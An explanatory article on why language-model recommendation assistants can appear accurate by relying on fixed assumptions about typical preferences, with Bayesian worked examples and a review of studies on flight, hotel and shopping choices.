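# How assumptions about typical preferences can make a language model's recommendations accurate without learning from the user

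## Recommending from assumptions and learning from a user

Language models increasingly work as assistants that choose flights, hotels or shoes for people. An assistant can recommend the right flight because it has learned from the customer's earlier choices, or because it assumes that the customer, like most people, wants a low price and a short trip. A single good recommendation doesn't show which happened. The difference becomes visible when the customer has unusual tastes, or when the assistant receives feedback that should improve its recommendations.

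*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample exchange from its experiments. A traveller asks a model to pick one of three flights. The first leaves at 2:00 PM, takes two and a half hours with one stop and costs $370. The second leaves at 10:00 PM, takes about four and a half hours nonstop and costs $730. The third leaves at 3:36 PM, takes sixteen hours nonstop and costs $900. The model picks the first, which is both the cheapest and the quickest. The traveller replies that this is wrong and that the 10:00 PM flight was the right choice.

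Suppose the traveller keeps taking the late, expensive flight while the assistant keeps recommending the cheapest. A human travel agent would start looking at evening departures after two or three rounds. An assistant that never does so is applying a fixed rule that ignores the individual user. The same rule would have made the assistant seem to understand a thrifty traveller.

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) says that, without specific training, language models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option and do not infer what a particular user wants. This describes the original models, as released, before the fine-tuning (further training on examples) done in the paper's experiments. With real people as users, the original models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families did well early on and then failed to improve.

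### Prior, evidence and posterior

Probability theory has a standard account of how an assistant should learn from choices. The assistant begins with a *prior*: what it assumes about the user's preferences before it has any evidence about that user. The *evidence* here is a choice, the fact that the user took this flight and left those two. The *likelihood* is the probability that a user with given preferences would make that choice. A traveller who cares only about price would hardly ever take the $730 flight, whereas one who wants to leave as late as possible would nearly always take it. Prior and likelihood together yield the *posterior*, the assistant's belief about the user's preferences after taking the evidence into account. If θ (theta) stands for one possible set of preferences, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

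P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) × P(θ) ÷ P(choice)

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the choice so that the probabilities add up to one. Each posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice.

In an invented example, three choices are enough to overturn a strong assumption. An assistant is 90% sure that a traveller is thrifty. It expects a thrifty traveller to take the late, expensive flight one time in ten, and any other traveller to take it one time in two. When the traveller takes it, the weight for thrift becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the weight against becomes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability of thrift falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.14, or 64%. A second such choice lowers it to 26% and a third to 7%. An assistant can therefore learn from a user despite a strong prior, unless the prior gives the user's actual preference a probability of exactly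 zero, in which case no evidence can raise it.

Before the user makes a first choice, the assistant has no evidence about them and can rely only on its prior. Engineers call this a cold start, and *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a paper on recommending to new users, makes the same point about it. If the assistant recommends in exactly the same way after five choices, it is, for practical purposes, still relying only on its prior.

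### The flight task

Qiu and colleagues used a simple task to test whether language models move away from their initial assumptions. In each of five rounds, an assistant and a user see three new flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one flight. The user then tells it whether the recommendation was correct and, if not, which flight they preferred. The assistant learns from the opening message that the user has stable likes and dislikes, which it must work out. It may not answer that it needs more information, so the user's choices are its only evidence.

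The users in the main experiments are programs. Each simulated user chooses according to a reward function, the list of weights that says how much the user likes or dislikes high values of each feature. The reward of a flight o is

r(o) = θ · φ(o) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄

where φ (phi) holds the flight's four features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and θ holds the user's four weights. The number of stops takes three values and the other features take eleven each, which makes 3 × 11³ = 3,993 possible flights. A weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. On price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, −0.5 a weak one, 0 indifference, and the positive values a taste for expensive flights. The user computes the reward of all three flights and takes the highest, choosing at random if there is a tie.

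Five possible weights on each of four features give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues excluded the combination with four zeros, which would describe a user with no preferences, so they had 624 simulated users. Some of these users rank flights identically. For example, a user with a weight of −0.5 on every feature ranks flights the same way as a user with a weight of −1 on every feature, because halving all the weights halves all the rewards and doesn't change their order.

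The table applies the formula to the three flights from the opening exchange. It gives their features, rounded to the nearest step used in the task, and each flight's reward for two of the 624 users. User A has weights (0, 0, 0, −1) and cares only about a low price. User B has weights (0, −0.5, −1, −0.5) and cares most about avoiding stops, but also likes short and cheap flights.

| Flight | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price | Reward for A | Reward for B |
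|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 PM, $370 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 10:00 PM, $730 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| 3:36 PM, $900 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.85 |

User A takes the $370 flight. User B likes low prices but takes the $730 flight because avoiding the stop matters more to B than saving money. Choosing an expensive flight once therefore doesn't show that a user prefers expensive flights, and the assistant needs further rounds to distinguish between the possible explanations.

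The recommendations made during the five rounds would be a noisy measure of learning, because much depends on which flights happen to come up. Qiu and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on 100 held-out option sets, which are new sets of three flights never used for feedback. They run this test after every round in a separate branch of the conversation, so nothing from it carries over into the next round. Accuracy is the share of held-out sets on which the assistant names the flight the user would have taken, and random guessing gets one in three. The learning curve plots accuracy against the number of rounds of feedback. Its starting point, before any feedback, is the no-history score.

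The researchers test a model's recommendations in two ways. For a direct prediction, they ask the model to recommend a flight. For a belief-based prediction, they ask it to rate the user's preference on each feature from 1 to 5, then calculate from those ratings which flight the user should want. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The simulation makes two simplifications. Users always choose the flight with the highest reward, and all 624 users are equally common. Of these, 250 prefer cheaper flights, 250 prefer more expensive ones and 124 have no preference about price, which is very different from real travellers. Because this population has no typical customer, assumptions about typical preferences can be of little help.

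### The Bayesian Assistant

A learning curve is hard to interpret without a standard for comparison. Qiu and colleagues use the Bayesian Assistant, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly to update its probabilities about the user. Exact updating is feasible because there are only 624 possible users, so the program can store a probability for each.

In most of the experiments, the program starts with a uniform prior, which gives each of the 624 users a probability of 1/624. When the real user makes a choice, the program assigns each user on the list a likelihood of 1 if that user would have made the same choice and 0 if not. Multiplying each user's probability by this likelihood removes the users who would have chosen differently, and the remaining users share the probability equally.

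To recommend a flight, the program averages the weights of the users still on the list and picks the flight with the highest reward under that average. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as maximising expected utility, which is the reward averaged over everyone the user might still be. The two descriptions are equivalent because the reward is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights first or the rewards afterwards gives the same number. The experiments score whether the recommendation is the user's favourite flight. The flight with the highest expected reward may not be the one most likely to be the favourite, so the Assistant is a very good but imperfect standard for this task.

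Before the traveller from the opening makes any choice, the average of all 624 lists is zero on every feature, because for each user who likes a feature, another dislikes it equally. All flights therefore score the same, and the first recommendation is a guess. The traveller takes the 10:00 PM flight for $730, which leaves 149 users for whom that flight was the single best option. Their average weights are 0.60 for departure time, −0.46 for duration, −0.34 for stops and 0.14 for price. The Assistant now leans towards short, nonstop flights that leave late, and it gives price little weight.

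Let the second round offer three non-stop flights of equal length, at 9:12 AM for $280, at 2:00 PM for $550 and at 6:48 PM for $820. Only departure time and price differ, and under the average weights the evening flight wins. The Assistant recommends it after a single round of feedback, where the fixed rule would have named the $280 flight again. The traveller does take the evening flight, and the list shrinks further:

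| Choices seen | Users left | Prefer cheaper | Indifferent to price | Prefer more expensive | Average price weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | 250 | 124 | 250 | 0 |
| One | 149 | 45 | 32 | 72 | 0.14 |
| Two | 109 | 14 | 26 | 69 | 0.42 |

The share of users who prefer cheaper flights drops from 40% to 30% and then to 13%. The last fourteen all have the strongest preference for late departures and a weak preference for low prices. Offering a cheap late flight alongside an expensive early one would help identify them, so how much the Assistant learns in a round depends on which three flights the user chooses from.

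Because a likelihood of 0 is final, this bookkeeping would permanently rule out the user's true weights after one careless choice. The simulated users never choose carelessly, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these users are highly simplified, since people do not always take the option they like best and may change their minds over time. The list of possible users also grows fast as features are added, and eight features would give 5⁸ − 1 = 390,624 users. For ordinary online shopping, where one customer wants a machine-washable shirt and another a bed with drawers, it is hard to write down a list at all.

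### Where the task came from

The task descends from FlightPref, a game that Lin, Fried and colleagues devised to study how people talk about what they want (*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, 2022). They paired online workers, one as the user and one as the assistant. The user received a secret reward function over eight flight features, including the airline, and described the flight they wanted. In later rounds the assistant could guess or ask for another description, and the pair earned points for correct guesses and lost points for wrong ones. The workers produced 2,568 descriptions in 813 games.

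Lin and colleagues were interested in how users word their requests. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive has probably revealed that they like JetBlue, but they may still prefer cheap flights when all else is equal. User B above shows the same ambiguity, with stops in place of the airline. Lin and colleagues were already using much of the same method in 2022: five possible weights, a uniform prior, averaging over the posterior, and a test on 1,000 held-out sets of three flights. One of their ideas for later work was a more natural prior, for instance that people tend to prefer cheaper flights.

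In a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a simple flight task of this kind. In this task, the assistant had only the user's choices to go on, instead of descriptions. The full study followed in March 2025, with more model families, human participants and training experiments, and *Nature Communications* published it in 2026.

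Later studies have also used this task. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to eight features and lets the assistant ask the user questions before making a recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues, including two of the original authors, kept the four features and searched the models' internals for evidence of the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.

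## How a fixed assumption produces accurate recommendations

The 624 users of the flight task include no typical customer, but most real populations do. A smaller, invented example shows how much an assistant gains from knowing what is typical. In every round, the assistant sees two flights, one cheap and slow, the other expensive and fast. Eighty percent of users are thrifty and prefer the cheap flight, and the other 20% are hurried and prefer the fast one. The assistant knows these proportions but not which kind of user it is serving.

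### Users who choose without error

Suppose that users always take the flight they prefer. An assistant that always recommends the cheap flight is right for thrifty users, who make up 80% of the total, and wrong for hurried ones, so it scores 80% in every round. A Bayesian learner also recommends the cheap flight in the first round, because most users are thrifty, and it also scores 80%. Then it sees which flight the user takes. Only hurried users take the fast flight, so this one choice shows which kind of user it is serving, and the learner scores 100% from then on.

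The two assistants make identical recommendations in the first round. After that, both are 100% accurate for thrifty users, but for hurried users the learner is 100% accurate and the fixed rule is 0% accurate. The learner's 20-point advantage in average accuracy therefore comes entirely from hurried users, who make up a fifth of all users.

Language models show a milder version of this split. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can infer preferences that users reveal only indirectly in conversation. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were less accurate when a user's preference contradicted the stereotype. The paper attributes this to the models' reliance on prior assumptions about the population as a whole.

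### Users who sometimes choose against type

Real users are less predictable. A thrifty traveller may pay for the fast flight to get to a wedding on time. Now let every user take their preferred type of flight 80% of the time and the other type 20% of the time. The fixed rule is right in 80% of the rounds with thrifty users and in 20% of the rounds with hurried users:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

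An assistant that knew for certain which kind of user it was serving would still be right only 80% of the time, because it couldn't foresee the exceptions. Learning about the user can therefore add at most 12 percentage points to the fixed rule's 68% accuracy.

After one choice, even an ideal learner, which knows the proportions and the error rate and applies Bayes' rule exactly, has gained none of those 12 points. The learner starts with odds of 4:1 that the user is thrifty, because there are four thrifty users for every hurried one. A thrifty user is four times as likely as a hurried user to take the cheap flight, so if the user takes it, the odds rise to 16:1 and the learner recommends the cheap flight again. If the user takes the fast flight, the odds fall by the same factor to 1:1. Either recommendation would then be right half the time, so switching to the fast flight would not improve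 the learner's accuracy.

The average confirms this. The first choice is the cheap flight for 68% of users, and naming the cheap flight to them next time is right 76.5% of the time. The other 32% take the fast flight, and for them any recommendation is right 50% of the time:

0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

The learner's recommendations can't improve until the second choice. If the user takes the fast flight twice, the odds reach 1:4 and the learner switches to recommending the fast flight. This happens with 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 16% of users. For them, the fast flight is right 68% of the time and the cheap one 32%, so switching gains 36 points. Averaged over all users, the gain is 0.16 × 0.36 = 5.8 points, which raises the learner's score to 73.8%. The third choice adds nothing, for the same reason as the first, and the fourth raises the score to 76.5%.

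| Choices seen by the ideal learner | Thrifty users | Hurried users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| One, if it keeps to the cheap flight at even odds | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| One, if it switches to the fast flight at even odds | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Two | 77.6% | 58.4% | 73.8% |
| Four | 78.4% | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| Ten | 79.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |

The two rows for a single choice have the same average, but they differ greatly in which users get good recommendations. If the learner switches at even odds, accuracy rises from 20% to 68% for hurried users and falls from 80% to 68% for thrifty users. These changes cancel out in the average because there are four times as many thrifty users. Learning also makes recommendations slightly worse for the majority here, because a thrifty user who happens to take two fast flights in a row will then get the wrong recommendation more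 often.

### Why early evidence can be worth nothing

Economists have studied this flat first step since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued that a small amount of information can have no value at the margin. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that if a little information is worth nothing but a lot is worth something, its value must grow at an increasing rate somewhere in between. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when a decision-maker has only a few possible actions, each action is the best one for a range of beliefs. Evidence that keeps the belief within that range doesn't change the decision, so it has no value for that decision. In the flight example, the cheap flight is the best recommendation whenever the user is more likely than not to be thrifty, and one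 contrary choice moves the belief only to the edge of that range.

The first piece of evidence can improve accuracy, however. Whitmeyer shows that even a little evidence has value if it is the most useful evidence of a given amount, but that the first part of the least useful evidence is almost always worthless. In the flight example, the first choice could be replaced with a conversation in which one hurried user in ten mentions being glad to pay to save time, and thrifty users never say so. Only 2% of all users make the remark, but it proves that they are hurried. The learner's accuracy for the users who make it rises from 20% to 80%, which raises its average from 68% to 69.2%. An assistant that receives only ordinary choices has to wait for several that suggest the same preference.

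How long it has to wait depends on the population. Write m for the share of users in the majority and c for how often users choose their preferred type. An ideal learner changes its recommendation once contrary choices outnumber typical ones by n, where n is the smallest whole number for which

(c ÷ (1 − c))ⁿ > m ÷ (1 − m)

When m and c are both 80%, the right side is 4. The left side is 4 for one choice and 16 for two, so n is two. If users choose their preferred type only 60% of the time, each choice provides much less information, so n rises to four.

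A learning curve that stays flat for a round or two therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to learn. A long flat stretch is much stronger evidence. In the example, the ideal learner reaches 79.3% after ten choices, so a model still at 68% by then has missed nearly all of the possible improvement.

### Agreement, consistency and the room for learning

The example gives a general formula for populations with two kinds of user and two options. The fixed rule that favours the majority scores

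F = m × c + (1 − m) × (1 − c)

The ceiling is c, provided that users pick their preferred type at least half the time. The room for learning is the difference between the ceiling and F, which simplifies to

c − F = (1 − m) × (2c − 1)

The first factor is the size of the minority, and the second is how far users' choices are from a coin toss. If either is zero, learning about individuals gains nothing. The table applies the formula to several populations. Its last column is n, the number by which contrary choices must exceed the others before an ideal learner changes its recommendation.

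| Users in the majority | Choices that match the user's type | Fixed rule | Ceiling | Room for learning | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 20 points | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 80% | 12 points | 2 |
| 80% | 60% | 56% | 60% | 4 points | 4 |
| 95% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 3 points | 3 |
| 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% | 32 points | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1 |

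The fixed rule scores 68% in two of these populations, but learning could add up to 12 points in one and 32 in the other. A researcher who sees a score of 68% therefore can't tell how much accuracy the assistant is missing without also knowing the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on how the researcher scores the test. If the right answer is the flight the user prefers, rather than the one they happen to take, the ceiling in the original example is 100% and the fixed rule scores 80%.

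The same reasoning applies to any number of options and kinds of user. For each set of options, the best fixed rule recommends what the largest share of users would choose, while the best possible personal assistant recommends what each user is most likely to choose. The assistant is always at least as accurate as the fixed rule, and the two are equally accurate only when one recommendation suits everybody.

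Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010), in *Potential for Personalization*, measured this gap for web search. They asked people which results they personally found relevant to a query, then compared the best ranking for each person with the best single ranking for the group. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it placed the relevant results. For two people who searched for "slr digital camera", the search engine's ranking scored 0.52 and 0.23. The best shared ranking scored 0.97 and 0.96, and separate rankings would have scored 1 for both. Nearly all of the possible improvement for this pair could therefore have come from a better fixed ranking. The gap grows as more people share a ranking, so a pair understates what personalization could add for a large population. Teevan and colleagues also treated people's judgments as exact, which corresponds to 100% consistency in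 the formula.

Recommendations have a lower maximum accuracy for people whose choices vary. Engineers who build recommender systems call this limit the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) describes it as the point where variability in human behaviour stops a system from becoming much more accurate.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, take both limits into account. They define the room for personalization as the gap between the accuracy of a model that ignores individuals and the consistency of individual users. They then compared three datasets in which users choose the better of two texts. For each user, they calculated how often the majority's choice matched the user's own:

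| Dataset | Users | Match with the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with deliberately opposed tastes | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | Five people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight scoring programs standing in for people | 33–93% |

Training models to follow individual users helped most on P-SOUPS, where a fixed rule does little better than chance. On TL;DR, almost every personalized method did about as well as the model that ignored individuals. Dong and colleagues suppose that people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%, which would leave only 3 to 9 points to gain on that dataset. One user in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The model that ignored individuals failed this user, just as the fixed rule fails hurried travellers, but a separate model trained only on this user's choices did not.

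A fixed rule can also beat an assistant that has personal information but uses it badly. In *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of people's choices in narrative games, always predicting the most popular choice was right 36.4% of the time, while GPT-5, which received the user's earlier choices, was right 34.2% of the time. A conventional statistical method that finds patterns across many users' histories reached 37.7%, so the histories did contain some information about individuals. A better method might extract more from the same histories, so the possible gain from learning may exceed this method's 1.3-point lead over the popular choice.

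### Why evenly drawn users remove most of the advantage

If half of the users in the two-flight example are thrifty and half are hurried, the fixed rule scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, the same as guessing. The simulated users of Qiu and colleagues are balanced this way on every feature, because every user has a mirror image with the opposite weights. User B's mirror image, with weights (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5), likes long, expensive flights with many stops and ranks any three flights in the reverse order. The two are equally common, so a fixed rule's gains on B are cancelled by its losses on B's mirror image.

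With two options, the balance is exact and every fixed rule scores 50%. With three, a fixed rule can do slightly better than the one third that comes from guessing. Reversing a ranking turns first place into last, so equal numbers of users rank any given flight first and last. If s is the share of users who rank it second, the share who rank it first is

(1 − s) ÷ 2

This equals one third only if s is also one third. Suppose flights differed only in price. Every user with a preference would then want either the cheapest flight or the most expensive one, never the middle one, so always recommending the cheapest would score 50%.

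The effect is weaker with four features, because a flight with a middling price can still be somebody's favourite for its departure time or duration. It is still visible in the three flights from the opening exchange. If ties are split evenly, the $370 and $900 flights are each the favourite of 37% of the 624 users, while the $730 flight is the favourite of only 26%. These figures differ for other sets of flights, and a rough calculation puts the average score for always naming the cheapest flight at about 35%.

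A score slightly above one third on this task is therefore weak evidence of learning, and several original models scored about 37%. A low score with these users is also a poor guide to how a model would do with real customers. On the same task, the original Gemma 2 model scored around 60% when Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those that human participants had stated.

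A fixed assumption helps only when it matches what most users want, so with a different mix of users it can also do worse than guessing. For example, an assistant that always recommended the fast flight to the original population, 80% of whom are thrifty, would be right only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

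## What language models assume about people's preferences

How much a fixed assumption about preferences helps depends on what the model assumes. Researchers can ask the model to describe what an unknown user is likely to prefer. They can also have it make many choices on the user's behalf and infer how much weight it gives to price, speed or comfort. The two methods can give different results for the same model.

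### Asking a model for its prior

Qiu and colleagues asked models about the user's preferences, with one question per feature, before the user had chosen anything. For price, a rating of 1 meant a strong preference for cheaper flights, 3 meant no strong preference, and 5 meant a strong preference for more expensive ones. The five ratings correspond to the five weights of the simulated users, from −1 to 1.

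Qiu and colleagues wanted a probability for each of the five ratings, because a single rating wouldn't show how certain the model is. A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next word, and researchers can read these probabilities directly in openly available models. For those models, the team looked up the probabilities of "1" to "5" as the next word of the answer and rescaled them to add up to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro doesn't expose these probabilities to researchers, so the team asked it to write a percentage for each rating.

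After five rounds of feedback, belief-based predictions for Gemma 2 9B were 48% accurate when the researchers read off the probabilities, but 41% accurate when the model wrote them out. Differences between Gemma's prior and Gemini's may therefore reflect the method as well as the model. Both methods also treat the four features as independent, so they can't capture links between preferences. For instance, people who want cheap flights may accept more stops.

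### The stated priors of Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Qiu and colleagues report the priors of two models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B gave a high probability to "no strong preference" on every feature except the number of stops, where it moderately favoured fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro spread its probability over more of the ratings and leaned towards cheaper, shorter and earlier flights.

For comparison, 500 people rated their own preferences on the same scales before choosing flights. Most said they preferred cheaper flights, which matches Gemini's prior but not Gemma's. The original models, including Gemma, had recommended flights to real people fairly accurately from the start, and Qiu and colleagues suspected that the models' priors matched what people want. They concluded that Gemma's answers only partly supported this hypothesis.

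They also warn that Gemma's stated prior may not be the one behind its recommendations. The difference could change which of the three flights in the opening exchange it recommends. An assistant that cared only about avoiding stops would recommend one of the two nonstop flights, at $730 or $900, over the $370 flight with one stop. Someone who knew only Gemma's ratings would not expect it to do well with thrifty travellers.

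Gemma's stated prior has some connection with its behaviour. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each simulated user's weights lay from the average of Gemma's prior. For each unit of distance, the original model's accuracy after five rounds was about 10 points lower, while the Bayesian Assistant's hardly changed. But Gemma's prior is nearly neutral on everything except stops, so this distance probably reflects mostly whether the user likes stops. The result therefore provides little evidence about what Gemma assumes about price.

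Researchers can also infer a model's assumptions from its repeated estimates, without asking the model to describe them. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied this technique to GPT-4. In a flight example, the model would estimate what share of travellers prefer the cheaper of two flights, a program would use that estimate to simulate the choices of ten travellers, and the model would see those choices and estimate again. After many repetitions, the estimates should follow the model's prior regardless of the starting point. This holds only if the model reasons like a Bayesian and draws each estimate at random from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the case where a model decides deterministically and so doesn't draw its estimates at random.

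### Inferring preferences from hotel choices

Economists usually prefer to infer what people want from their choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that a user relied on it for all decisions, and had it choose between two hotel rooms 240 times. The rooms differed in view, floor, hotel club access, free minibar contents, smartphone use, cancellation terms and price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night). In the basic version, they told the model nothing else about the user.

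The researchers then fitted a statistical model called a multinomial logit to the choices. It scores each room as a weighted sum of its features, much like the reward function in the flight task. The higher a room's score relative to the other's, the more likely the language model is to choose it. Dividing a feature's weight by the size of the weight on price gives the willingness to pay, which is the price increase that would cancel out the feature's appeal. If free cancellation added 0.6 to the score and each extra HK$100 took off 0.2, free cancellation would be worth HK$300.

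The human benchmark comes from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong. All figures are in Hong Kong dollars per night:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 241 | 771 |
| Each additional floor | 8 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 | 437 |
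| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 68 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 12 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 378 | 122 |

All three models overestimate how much the guests value club access, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, and free cancellation, by a factor of 3 to 13. They underestimate the value of the view, which matters most to the guests. An assistant with these defaults would regularly book flexible rooms with club access for people who would rather have a harbour view.

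Some of these numbers depend heavily on how the prompt is written. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms, Gemini's figure for the smartphone rose from 12 to 160 and Llama's figure for the view fell from 511 to 193. When they removed the prompt's description of the club, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's figure for club access fell from 1,874 to 864. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, treats its own estimates as price equivalents that depend on the prompt, not as true willingness to pay. The benchmark also covers only one hotel, and people's tastes may have changed since 2015. Adjusting it for inflation raises the guests' figures by about 18% but doesn't change the overall pattern.

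### What past choices and user descriptions changed

In another version of the experiment, the prompt included three earlier choices in which the user took the cheaper room each time. This brought the models' valuations closer to the human benchmark than any other setting did. Llama's valuations improved on every feature, while GPT-4o's improved mainly on club access and cancellation. Three earlier choices of the more expensive room moved the valuations away from the benchmark, and multiplied the value the models placed on club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.4 for Gemini.

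The examples of cheaper choices seem to have improved the models' valuations by offsetting a default that was too high, rather than by teaching the models this user's preferences. The benchmark is an average over all guests, and someone who takes the cheaper room three times in a row is probably thriftier than average. If the models had estimated this user's preferences correctly, their valuations should arguably have ended up below the benchmark.

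A short description of the user could change the models' choices even more. For a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time. For a business traveller, the value the models placed on club access rose to between HK$9,746 and HK$14,162, compared with HK$513 among the hotel's actual business guests. Some increase made sense, because the prompt said that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Even so, the models replaced one general assumption with a cruder one about students or business travellers.

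### Differences between models and products

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 28 models and real hotels in New York. It estimated how much more a model would pay, at a price of $250 a night, for one extra point on the ten-point review score. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, the figure ranged from $68 to $1,071. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

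Gemma 2 9B had the lowest figure, $68. It therefore favored low prices most strongly of the 20 models when choosing hotels, even though its answers about flights indicated no strong preference on price. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns flights and the other hotels, and because Kireyev asked which option the model would choose, not what a user would want. But they give good reason to take the warning about stated priors seriously.

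Some models hardly responded to the hotels' features. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B, which Qiu and colleagues call Llama 3 8B, picked the first hotel. Picking the first option is also a fixed rule, but it involves no assumption about what people like.

Models do not always lean towards the cheaper option. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 everyday products. The prompts described the purchase as a treat, as a routine replacement, or only as something the user needed. When the prompt mentioned only the need, the models chose the premium version almost as often as they did for treats, and these choices were much closer to their choices for treats than to those for routine replacements. Van Steenkiste and Linzen's statement that models often assume everyone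 wants the cheapest option therefore describes some models and products better than others.

Language models tend to have stronger preferences than people do, whatever those preferences are. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), differences in price, rating, order and promotional wording shifted people's choices by about 7 percentage points on average, and shifted every model's choices by more. Even small price differences clearly affected the models' choices, and doubling the price added little to the effect. An agent that behaves this way almost follows a fixed rule of choosing the cheaper product, however little the user would save.

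### Assuming that people choose rationally

An assistant also needs an assumption about how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, studied this with 9,831 choices between gambles. For example, someone might choose between a certain $5 and a coin toss to win $12. The coin toss is worth more on average ($6), but many people would take the certain $5.

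When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to the human choices.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models saw, for instance, that someone had chosen one sweet over two others, and judged how strongly this suggested that the person liked it. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. People also interpret others' choices as more rational than they are, so a model with this bias can seem to understand people well.

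This assumption affects the likelihood in Bayes' rule, not the prior. In the two-flight example, suppose a thrifty traveller takes a single fast flight to get to a wedding. A learner who believed that travellers always take their preferred type of flight would conclude that this traveller was hurried. Overestimating people's consistency should therefore make an assistant change its recommendations too readily, so it can't explain why an assistant would never change them.

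Later studies support the finding for some models and qualify it for others, although they mostly examine the models' own choices instead of their predictions about people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and found that those trained to reason before answering chose nearly rationally. Ordinary conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people, and the researchers suggest that training in mathematics explains much of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless the prompt directs them otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models were more human-like on tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

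### Where the defaults may come from

Models first learn from huge collections of text, and much of what people write about flights concerns finding cheap or convenient ones. A model could pick up these typical preferences without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models come to assume people are rational in a similar way: editors remove mistakes and faulty reasoning from books and articles, so the text shows people as more logical than they are.

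Developers then train models on human judgments of their replies. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues conjectured in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that this stage teaches models to answer based on assumptions. The annotators who judge the replies usually compare alternative replies to a single message and don't see how the conversation would continue. A clarifying question helps only later in the conversation, so an annotator may prefer a reply that guesses what the user wants. Annotators must also guess what an unknown user would like, and if they guess wrong, the model learns their mistake.

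Herlihy and colleagues showed that GPT-4, then a leading model, behaved as the conjecture predicts. They gave it requests for films, gifts and plants that left out some of the user's requirements. Even when most were missing, GPT-4 usually made a recommendation straight away. When it asked up to three questions before recommending films, its recommendations met more of the user's requirements. But the researchers didn't train models with different annotators, so they couldn't show that annotation was the cause. The conjecture explains why a model guesses, but it explains less well why the guess should favour cheap flights or hotel clubs.

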